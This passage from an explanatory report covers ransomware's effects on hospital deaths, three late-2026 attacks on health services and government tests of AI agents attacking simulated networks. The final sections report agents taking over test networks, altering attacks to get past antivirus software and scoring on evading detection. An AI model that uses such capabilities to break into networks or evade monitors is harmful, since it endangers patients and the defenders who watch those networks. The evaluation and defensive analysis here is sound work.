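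Transfers could still distort the count, probably making it too low. If a hospital moves its sickest patients to another hospital and they die there, the first hospital's claims record a transfer rather than a death. McGlave and colleagues also found a smaller rise in mortality, about half a percentage point, among people admitted during the first week of an attack. They put less weight on that figure because hospitals were by then choosing whom to admit.

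A more serious reason to doubt the estimate is that, in the 2023 version, the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. One possible explanation is that an attack delays the paperwork and transport needed to send dying patients home or to a hospice, so more of them die in hospital but the total number of deaths doesn't rise. Another is that the attacks did kill patients, but the effect was too small to stand out among all the other deaths within a month of a hospital stay.

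The abstract of the journal version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports only one health outcome, the rise in deaths in hospital. It does not mention that the team also looked at deaths after discharge and at readmissions, and in 2023 found no rise in either.

Some other results make a real effect more plausible. In the 2023 version, the rise was larger (1.28 to 1.87 points) in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care. Straw and colleagues note that it was also larger among patients in intensive care and those with several long-term illnesses, who are most easily harmed by lapses in care. It was larger for Black patients too, at about 2.2 points, which fits earlier research on which patients suffer when hospitals are overstretched.

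The result for severe attacks is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified those attacks partly from news coverage. Reporters are more likely to write about diverted ambulances at a hospital where patients are doing badly, so some attacks may have been classed as severe partly because patients were harmed.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 163 hospitals, because one attack can hit many hospitals in the same chain, and there were only 74 separate attacks. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, the estimated rise fell only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.15 points, but the confidence interval then just included zero.

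Estimates of deaths also depend on what counts as an attack. In 2019 researchers at Vanderbilt University reported that deaths among heart patients rose at hospitals in the months and years after a data breach. They took their cases from the US health department's list of breaches, which also includes mislaid laptops and staff who looked at records without permission. Krebs on Security (2019) nevertheless described the study as covering hospitals hit by "a data breach or ransomware attack". The researchers thought the harm came from the security measures that hospitals introduced afterwards, which could slow doctors down. That may be true, but it would not show that ransomware itself causes deaths.

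McGlave and colleagues solved that problem by limiting their list to ransomware attacks. A smaller problem is that some hospitals may never have disclosed an attack. If a few of these are in the comparison group, the estimated effect will be too small.

The data also stop at the end of 2021, long before the attacks that diverted ambulances in New Mexico and New Hampshire in late 2026. The share of attacks that affected several sites at once had already risen from 18% in 2016 to 70% in 2021, according to Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*. Neprash is leading a new study of rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*), but its results are not yet available.

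### Hospitals near an attacked one

On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, whose four hospitals handle about a quarter of inpatients in San Diego County. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues studied the strain on two nearby emergency departments, described earlier, in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. They compared 6,114 visits in the four weeks before the attack with 7,039 during it and 6,704 in the four weeks after.

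Those numbers are large enough to show that the departments became more crowded. The study is weaker evidence that the attack was the cause, because it covers one attack in one city and has no comparison group. Daily visits rose from 218 before the attack to 251 during it, but were still at 239 after Scripps had recovered, so something else, perhaps the season or the course of the pandemic, may have caused part of the increase.

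The study looked at strokes but did not measure deaths. Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 to 47, but the typical patient waited no longer for a brain scan (18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack). Staff apparently kept the most urgent patients moving while others waited or gave up and left. With so few strokes, however, the study could easily have missed a modest delay.

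A later study by Pham and colleagues examined patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. According to Straw and colleagues' account of the study, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack.

This fall in survival is an unreliable measure of the attack's effect. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, and two more would have tripled it to 14%. Survival after a cardiac arrest also depends heavily on whether a bystander starts chest compressions and how quickly an ambulance arrives. With so few patients, bad luck on either could explain much of the fall. It is plausible that the attack reduced survival, since diverted ambulances take longer. But multiplying the difference by the number of cardiac arrests in a larger city would not give a reliable estimate of deaths there.

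Larger studies have confirmed that attacks crowd nearby hospitals, but not that they increase deaths there. *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*, a summary of research by Abouk and Powell on California hospitals, reports that emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7% during the weeks after an attack. In a study of hospitals across the United States, Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. They estimated that the death rate for these patients at hospitals in the same area rose by 0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15.

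The national figures do not contradict the cardiac arrest study. Cardiac arrests are a tiny share of hospital admissions, so even a large fall in survival would barely change the overall death rate. The national figures also cannot rule out a rise of 0.4 percentage points, which could still mean many deaths because neighbouring hospitals have so many patients.

San Diego may also be an unusually safe place for patients to be diverted, because other large hospitals are close by. A University of Minnesota team compared 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals that had suffered ransomware attacks. Straw and colleagues report that the distance and travel time to the nearest working hospital were four to seven times greater for the rural hospitals.

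### Studies that found no extra deaths

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 80 NHS hospitals in England. Ghafur and colleagues, as summarised by Dameff and colleagues, found fewer admissions and emergency visits that week but no difference in deaths. However, WannaCry was a mild test, because it was stopped in less than a day and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly. The result suggests that hospitals can cope with a short outage, but it provides little evidence about the effects of an attack that lasts a month.

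Another English study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher for 2017. But the index covers the whole year, and one day of disruption in May is unlikely to have had such a large effect on it. More likely, the hospitals with outdated computers had other problems too, and more of their patients would have died that year even without the attack.

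Zhao and colleagues compared years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in deaths, length of stay or the severity of patients' injuries. In their review, Straw and colleagues describe this study as one of the more rigorous they examined, but suggest that such measures may be poorly suited to detecting the harm. They are probably right, because a few weeks of higher mortality would be almost impossible to see in a yearly average. Dameff and Tully co-wrote both the review and the San Diego study, so the review is not an independent check on that study.

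The US cyber-security agency, CISA, tried a less direct method. According to Becker's Hospital Review, its early analysis found that once a certain share of an area's intensive care beds were full, excess deaths became more likely two to six weeks later. Hospitals in Vermont reached that point during a ransomware attack in October 2020. But CISA inferred deaths from crowding instead of counting them, and did so during a pandemic that was filling intensive care beds everywhere.

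### Why official counts can stay near zero

Britain's health department recorded no excess deaths from the cyber incidents of 2024 (see the previous section), and no official count anywhere comes close to one death a month. Poor reporting is part of the reason. Hospital staff usually report mistakes on computers, which an attack may disable. Jeff Tully told Michigan Public (2023) that this is partly why there is so little detailed information about individual patients. Straw and colleagues write that some staff said on Reddit they were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported problems. Hospitals also have to worry about being sued.

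Even perfect reporting would miss most of these deaths. The 5,430 patients in the example average roughly 35 per attacked hospital, and one or two of them would be expected to die even without an attack. The estimated effect is less than one extra death for every two hospitals, which no hospital manager could distinguish from chance.

If an investigator examined each of the 272 deaths in the example and asked whether the attack had probably caused it, the answer would have to be "probably not" every time. About 69 of the 272 deaths were extra, so without other evidence the chance that the attack caused any given death is about one in four, and probably lower because these patients were sicker than average. Each decision would be reasonable, but the official count would be zero even though about 69 people had died because of the attacks.

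A few deaths would stand out because the records showed exactly what went wrong, as Kidd's lawsuit says they did at Springhill. Those are the deaths that reach the courts and newspapers, but they are a poor guide to the total because a late blood test or a missing drug history is much more common than a doctor's written note that the death was preventable.

Some deaths would go uncounted under all of these methods. A hacker stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and used them to blackmail patients. Straw and colleagues report that this contributed to one patient's suicide. Because that patient was not in hospital, the death would not have appeared in a hospital's incident reports or in a comparison of inpatient death rates.

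## Three attacks on health services in late 2026

Within one fortnight in autumn 2026, attacks hit a large hospital network in New Mexico, the French national blood service and a small hospital in New Hampshire. All three are too recent to appear in the studies of ransomware deaths.

| Service | What failed | For how long | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico Health System | Staff computers, by the hospital's account | Two hours of ambulance diversion; clinics reopened the next day | Fast containment, and other hospitals nearby |
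| French blood service | Temperature settings of cold rooms at three sites | Not disclosed, but staff noticed the same night | The service's own alarms, and other cold stores |
| Monadnock Community Hospital, New Hampshire | Servers, and for a week the phones | More than three weeks, and still unresolved on 3 December | Urgent care continued on site; other hospitals took the ambulances |

None of the three organisations has announced a death. The two hospitals could still report one, as King's College Hospital took a year to confirm the death linked to the Synnovis attack.

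### Two hours without a trauma centre

On Monday 26 October, a phone alert told staff at the University of New Mexico's hospitals to turn off and unplug every desktop computer and take their mobile devices off the hospital Wi-Fi, according to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). The university's hospital system runs the state's only children's hospital, its only burn unit and its only Level 1 trauma centre, the American term for a hospital equipped to treat the most severe injuries.

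That evening, UNM Health Sciences Center (2026), the part of the university that includes the hospitals, said it had limited new patients from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m. Other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe took them instead. The centre then brought its systems back in phases. The clinics reopened on Tuesday, and by Wednesday the centre described all its facilities as fully functional.

ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026) puts the network's emergency visits at about 100,000 a year, an average of 23 every two hours. The early-afternoon figure is probably somewhat higher, but most of those patients would not have needed a trauma centre. Anyone badly hurt at one o'clock, for example in a car crash, was in danger because the nearest hospital of the same standard was in another state.

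The closure of more than 30 clinics affected many more people. The network handles about 900,000 outpatient visits a year, or roughly 3,500 on a working day. *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026) refers to "dozens" of cancelled surgeries and appointments, which looks low for an afternoon without clinics. The real number was probably at least in the hundreds.

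The hospital's own defence caused some of this disruption. Unplugging a computer stops an intruder from using it to reach other machines, but it also stops a nurse from using it to look up a patient's allergies. The hospital had to decide whether to unplug computers before it could know how far the intruders had got, and its quick recovery suggests it chose well.

### What the hospital said and what the hackers said

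A ransomware group called BYOD claimed the attack on Monday evening. It said it had compromised 36,000 machines at the hospital and on the university's main campus, and had stolen information about patients, students and employees. Hospital officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices, the computers that staff work on, not the core servers. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports both accounts and says the FBI was conducting a forensic analysis.

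The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a large university could own many thousands of desktops and laptops. The risk to patients depends on whether the attackers reached the servers. A desktop usually holds little data that isn't also stored elsewhere, so a technician can wipe it, reinstall its software and give it back. Servers hold the records and run the programs that every desktop depends on. If attackers lock the servers, the hospital has to rebuild each one, restore its data and check that the intruders have left no way back in.

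The quick recovery supports the hospital's account. If BYOD had locked the core servers, the clinics could hardly have reopened the next morning. Technicians are also unlikely to have cleaned 36,000 computers by Wednesday, so BYOD either inflated its count or included computers it could reach but had not damaged.

However, the recovery is not evidence against the claim of theft, because an intruder with an ordinary employee's account can copy files from a shared drive without disabling anything. Working out whose data was stolen can take a long time, as it did after the Synnovis attack.

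On Tuesday BYOD apologised, saying it had not known the devices were used to help patients, and offered free keys to unlock them. The Düsseldorf attackers also handed over a key once they learned they had hit a hospital. But BYOD kept the data it said it had stolen, and offered to destroy people's personal information if they got in touch and paid $2,500. The hospital said it had paid no ransom, and told patients and staff not to reply.

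BYOD had emerged only the month before and had named a handful of victims. Ransomware criminals often regroup under new names, so a new group that disrupts a major hospital within weeks may consist of experienced people rather than novices with a capable AI model. No investigator has publicly reported that AI played a part, and a hospital spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the incident involved ransomware.

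### More than three weeks in New Hampshire

Monadnock Community Hospital in Peterborough has 25 beds and serves parts of three mostly rural counties. Its network began to fail on the afternoon of Sunday 8 November. By Monday the phones were down and ambulances were going elsewhere.

The hospital first described the problem as a server outage. DysruptionHub asked twice whether the cause was cyber-related, according to its report *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). The hospital replied that it was working with outside experts, and later that it was investigating the cause.

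On 16 November, hospital leaders confirmed in an email that a "cyber incident" had caused the outage (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident*). Federal law enforcement is investigating. An attack is by far the most likely explanation, although "cyber incident" is a vaguer term. In the published accounts, the hospital does not say who was responsible, how they got in or whether they demanded money.

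The outage lasted much longer than the hospital expected. The hospital first cancelled some major elective surgery until 23 November, then extended this to the end of the month, but the outage continued past that date too. On 1 December, the hospital's leaders wrote that they had restored "several internal programs", which they described as smaller ones, but they gave no date for the rest (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*).

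EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports that the hospital was still diverting ambulances on 3 December, after 24 days. This was nearly 300 times as long as the diversion in New Mexico. It was still adding to the load at Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which was asking crews to take less urgent patients to other hospitals.

Monadnock kept many services running. Patients who could get to the emergency department by themselves could still use it, and surgeons still performed emergency operations. The laboratory prioritized urgent tests and samples from inpatients, the emergency department and the birthing unit. Minor procedures such as endoscopies and carpal tunnel surgery went ahead, but outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments did not.

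Patients could also still read their health information through the hospital's online portal in the first week, possibly because an outside company hosts the portal on its own servers. If so, relying on a supplier helped the hospital in this case.

### Why recovery time matters

Delaying a scan by a day rarely does much harm, but delaying it by a month can if the scan would have found a cancer. Each extra day of diversion means that more emergency patients have to travel further. Staff get better at working on paper as an outage goes on, but this does not replace the scans and blood tests that the hospital has cancelled.

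Nobody may ever be able to measure how the Monadnock outage affected patients. The rise in deaths that Neprash and colleagues estimated would mean about 0.3 extra deaths in a full hospital of 25 patients, not counting anyone whose ambulance went to another hospital.

Which machines failed probably explains part of the difference between the two hospitals. UNM says it lost staff computers, while Monadnock lost servers. Money and staffing may also have mattered. UNM's own security teams started work at once, whereas Monadnock brought in outside experts, as most hospitals its size would have to. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations.

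Large hospitals can also be slow to recover. In March 2026, a ransomware attack disrupted care for weeks at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre and only children's hospital. The Israeli hospital described earlier, about 20 times the size of Monadnock, also waited weeks for its full patient records. Its laboratory system, which doctors would most want restored early, came back much sooner.

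The US government now plans to help hospitals recover from cyber-attacks. On the day of the New Mexico attack, the White House announced Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals. Greig reports that part of the plan is to bring in physical backup devices after an attack so that a hospital can keep providing critical care. Monadnock's network failed 13 days after the announcement, too soon to expect the pilot to have protected it.

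No investigator has publicly reported the use of AI in the Monadnock incident. The hospital has not explained how the attackers got into its network, so nothing suggests that the attack required more skill than an ordinary criminal has.

### Freezers set to 110 °C

The French incident affected blood products rather than patient records. The Établissement français du sang (EFS) collects, prepares and distributes blood across France. EFS (2026) said on 3 November that a cyber incident at a supplier of refrigeration equipment had altered the settings of cold rooms at three of its sites. Somebody had set the temperature and defrosting thresholds very high.

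The cold rooms held plasma, the liquid part of blood, some for transfusion and some for making medicines. Doctors give plasma to certain patients who are bleeding heavily or whose blood does not clot properly. The rooms also held donor samples, and EFS had at first mentioned only the samples.

*Cyberattaque contre l'EFS* (Lazzaroni, 2026), drawing on the weekly newspaper Le Canard enchaîné, names the supplier as Coolworld. It reports that the freezers normally ran at about -30 °C and that the attackers changed the setting to 110 °C. Nobody has published the temperatures that the rooms or the plasma actually reached. Refrigeration units aren't designed to heat a room to 110 °C, so such a setting would more likely stop the cooling and let the room warm slowly towards the temperature of the building, perhaps with some extra heat from the defrosting system.

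Even slow warming could have ruined the stock. The freezers usually run at -30 °C, and French guidance calls for frozen plasma to stay at -25 °C or below. After a long enough break in the cold chain, EFS might have had to withdraw everything in the room.

An on-call technician noticed the abnormal rise during the night of 1 to 2 November. EFS credits its own monitoring and alarm systems for the detection. Staff brought some of the equipment back under control, shut down the rest and moved its contents to other cold stores. EFS says that it lost no blood products and that collection and distribution continued as normal.

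### The supermarket attacks

Attackers had already done something similar to food on the night of 11 October, when they took over refrigeration controllers at supermarkets across France. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the number of stores at roughly 700 and reports that no group had claimed responsibility. In some stores the attackers reportedly set the defrosting temperature to 50 °C. One shop in Haguenau, in eastern France, lost more than €200,000 of stock, according to *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026).

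The government's cyber-security alert of 12 October, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), suggests that the weakness was fairly basic. It warns against leaving the controllers' management pages open to the internet and advises owners to disconnect them or restrict access to them.

Nine days later, Vincent Strubel, head of France's cyber-security agency, ANSSI, reminded the Senate that laboratories and pharmacies use the same kind of refrigeration. On 2 November, the day EFS's cold rooms malfunctioned, new attacks on supermarkets came to light in six other European countries.

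Lazzaroni stresses that nobody has shown a technical link between these incidents, though it is natural to suspect that the same people were behind them all. It is not public whether the blood service's cold rooms used any of the makes of controller that failed in the supermarkets.

No investigator has publicly reported the use of AI in the attack on the blood service's supplier either. The scale of the supermarket attacks doesn't imply that the attackers used AI. Changing settings at 700 stores in one night almost certainly took some automation, but if the controllers were open to the internet, an ordinary script of the kind attackers have used for decades could have sent the same command to each of them.

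### How altering equipment differs from disabling records

Refrigeration controllers are operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as freezers, pumps or power supplies. Researchers have begun testing AI agents on simulations of such equipment, as the next section describes. Attacks on this equipment endanger patients differently from attacks on records.

When ransomware locks a hospital's records, everybody knows within minutes. Care becomes slower and more error-prone, but staff can see the problem and work around it. The hospital may be able to restore the records from a backup.

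A wrong setting on a freezer may go unnoticed, because the freezer keeps running and nobody is waiting for it to do anything. Restoring the correct setting from a backup does not save plasma that has already spoiled. A bag that has thawed and refrozen can look much like one that never thawed, so without a reliable temperature record EFS could not have been sure which bags were safe to give to patients.

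In other respects, an attack on equipment can be easier to deal with. A network may take weeks to rebuild, but a technician who knows that a freezer is warming can reset it, switch it off or move the plasma to another one. A full freezer also warms slowly. The outcome depends mostly on how soon somebody notices, which is why the blood service fared much better than Monadnock has so far.

That makes the French case a mild test. A freezer gives staff some time to react, but equipment attached to a patient, such as the bedside monitors the FDA warned about, may give them very little.

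### What makes an alarm independent

Most refrigeration systems can raise an alarm when they get too warm, but whoever controls the system may also control the alarm. EFS said that the attackers had raised "temperature thresholds" but did not say whether these included the temperature at which the supplier's equipment would raise an alarm. If they did, the plasma could have thawed without triggering that alarm.

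An independent alarm has its own thermometer and its own way of alerting someone, so changing the freezer's settings does not affect it. To hide the warming, an attacker would have to know about this second system and break into it too. *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026) concludes that EFS's own monitoring was decisive. EFS has not described how separate its alarms are from the supplier's network, so it is possible that they were partly exposed and the attackers did not look for them.

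This kind of protection would work against a criminal or an AI agent, however skilled they were and however they got in. It would work equally well if the cause were a faulty compressor. It is fairly cheap, since a blood bank needs thermometers and a rota of technicians anyway.

An alarm covers only what somebody has thought to measure. A thermometer is an obvious choice for a freezer, but no equally simple device would alert a ward that it had received another patient's blood result. Even a perfect alarm would have been little use to EFS without another cold store that had room for the plasma.

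## Testing whether AI can take over a simulated network

Nobody has publicly linked AI to any of the attacks described so far, so the evidence about what AI could do in such an attack comes mainly from tests. The most relevant tests cover the work attackers do inside a victim's network, which criminals have found harder to buy than stolen passwords or ransomware. For one of these tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks.

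### How The Last Ones works

The range imitates a small company's network, with about 20 computers in four subnets (partly separate sections of the network). The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, as if an attacker had already bought a stolen password, and tries to take over the network and copy out data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

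AISI divides the route into 32 steps. The agent either completes a step or doesn't, and most steps depend on earlier ones. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the agent begins by exploring the network and breaking into a web application, then steals log-in details and uses them to move between machines. Later it has to reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program, which means working out what it does without seeing its source code, and tamper with the system the company uses to release its software. These later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so an agent that has finished 16 steps has done much less than half the work.

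Five AISI researchers describe the testing method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The agent works through a command line and can write and run Python programs. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to handle at once, the model writes a summary of the older part and continues from there. The model is told whether it has completed the whole attack, but gets no credit or encouragement along the way.

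Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. The total includes everything the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads much of its own record before each new command. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, cost about $85.

AISI usually runs each model ten times and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. The average is the better measure of progress between models. The number of complete runs matters more for a real victim, although an attacker who gets only two-thirds of the way through a hospital's network could still do a lot of damage.

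### Why AISI moved beyond puzzles

Most earlier tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Puzzles cost little to run and are easy to mark, so they are useful for following trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the tasks models can complete with the time experts need for them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends so clearly that the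 test could barely measure them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

But a puzzle has a known answer, and the model can assume that there is something to find. In a network, a password found on one machine may become useful only hours later, on another. The agent has to remember it and decide which of many leads to follow. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) gave the puzzles' lack of realism and limited complexity as reasons for building ranges. He also said that the puzzles represented defenders' monitoring poorly, a weakness that The Last Ones shares.

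### From almost no progress to complete attacks

In March 2026 the NCSC reviewed 18 months of results on a simulated company network, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises its account. The best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the newest completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart 18 months earlier. No model had completed the whole attack. The models did much worse at reverse engineering and at operations that required managing several processes at once.

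A few weeks later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model, which AISI tested in May, did even better.

| Reported (2026) | Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
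| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | The two strongest public closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The July figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI produced jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model covered in the next section. By then, four publicly available closed models, which only their developers can run, had completed the range. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate comparison that The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

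Ten runs are too few to distinguish reliably between models with similar success rates. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of its ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. Luck could explain the whole difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. It is very unlikely to explain the rise over the full two years, which appears in the average number of steps as well as in complete runs.

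The oldest models also had smaller token budgets. AISI stopped GPT-4o, for example, at 10 million tokens, so the fair comparison with newer models is at 10 million tokens, not 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues found on several kinds of test that a larger budget helps recent models more than old ones. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do even better with more than 100 million tokens, so these results probably understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with the same models.

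### How small gains in reliability add up

If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently and with the same probability, the chance of completing the attack would be that probability raised to the 32nd power.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.7% | about 65% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right would almost never complete a run. Going from three complete runs in ten in April to six or seven in July would take an improvement of only 2.4 percentage points in the success rate at each step, which means failing about a third as often. A modest technical advance could therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

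An agent can also retry a failed step. If each try had an independent 70% chance of success, the agent would have a 97.3% chance of completing the step within three tries. More tokens help partly because they allow more retries.

Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, and the April results show signs of this. Mythos Preview finished roughly 220 steps across all ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the seven failed runs, or about 18 each. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. With only seven failed runs, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits TechInformed's description of the later steps as harder.

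Success at one step also affects later steps. An agent that finds an administrator's password early may get through several later steps easily. If it wastes half its tokens on a dead end, it has fewer left for the rest of the attack. A model that cannot do reverse engineering will fail at the same place every time. AISI warns that the charts cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

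The arithmetic is therefore a poor forecast for any particular network. If a model fails because it lacks one skill, its successor may go straight from never finishing to nearly always finishing.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the institute's hardest range, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come first on that older range, failed every attempt. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

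The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route through it, but they left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

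GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI says the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, and that it had seen none of this on its ranges before. The jump is therefore more likely to have come from a new skill than from slightly better reliability at the old ones.

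Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an error by the people who set up the range also gave the model a head start. A correctly configured network might have taken longer to break or resisted some of the attempts. Real administrators make similar mistakes, but this one left Zero Energy a little less secure than its designers intended.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, has done less well on the harder tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security and reports that Mythos 5 did not complete the hardest one. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so this result is better evidence of how quickly the tests are becoming outdated than of a lasting difference between the two companies.

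### The industrial range

Many of the systems that keep patients alive are machines rather than records. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on operational technology.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to pass through first, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May, becoming the first model to complete both ranges.

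That result makes an AI attack on equipment more plausible, but it covers one simulated site. Machines such as hospital ventilators, water pumps and freezers take commands in different ways, and a wrong command has different effects on each. The attackers who changed the settings of French cold rooms may also have needed much less skill than Cooling Tower requires. If they went in through a supplier's badly protected controls, they could have skipped the office network.

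### A separate check from Fudan University

The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and the newer, harder ranges are all AISI's own, so a test by another team is useful. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests from Fudan University in Shanghai that other researchers can download and run. In the first part, an agent looks for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, as an attacker would when trying to get in from the internet. In the second, the agent starts with a foothold and tries to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total.

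The researchers tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints about where the weaknesses were, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three runs out of ten, but the similarity between this 30% and Fudan's 31.7% is a coincidence. The Fudan figure is the share of many separate tasks that the model completed, while the AISI figure is the share of attempts in which it completed one long attack. In both tests, a leading model of spring 2026 could do a substantial part of the work but could not yet do it reliably.

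The low score on web applications is relevant to hospitals because The Last Ones starts the agent inside the network, so it doesn't test whether the agent could get in from the internet. An attacker who can't buy or steal a way in has to find one, and GPT-5.5 missed most of those available. The hints roughly doubled its score, so part of its difficulty was knowing where to look. A model with access to a program's source code would find vulnerabilities more easily, and the next section covers Mythos Preview's record of finding them that way.

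Some of the Fudan networks also had defences, including antivirus software, tools that watch for suspicious behaviour, and honeypots (decoy machines that raise an alarm when somebody accesses them). The agents sometimes changed their attacks to get past the antivirus software. They also set off honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have followed.

### How the ranges compare with a hospital

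The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against a well-defended one. Zero Energy answers part of that question, because the network was much better protected, although it still had no security team watching it.

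A defender watching the network could make a big difference. During the October attack in New Mexico, the university's hospitals told staff to unplug every desktop computer. An agent that needs 15 hours gives defenders time to decide on such a step, if somebody notices the agent. According to the NCSC's March account, AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Later models may not have become much better at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, gives separate scores for different groups of skills. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. This gap between breaking in and staying hidden is probably the best news for defenders in any of these results.

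Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems at odds with the same model's perfect record on Zero Energy. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". A network can follow most good security practices and still have one account with more access than it needs, and an agent with two days to search has a fair chance of finding that account.

Noisy activity exposes an attack only if someone is monitoring the network. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. A large hospital group may have staff watching its network all weekend, but a 25-bed hospital like Monadnock probably does not.

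Hospitals are also likely to have older and less consistent security than Zero Energy, because of the years of neglect that the RUSI researchers described. In November the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could uncover (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). The warning was not specific to hospitals, and no published test seems to have used a copy of a hospital's network.

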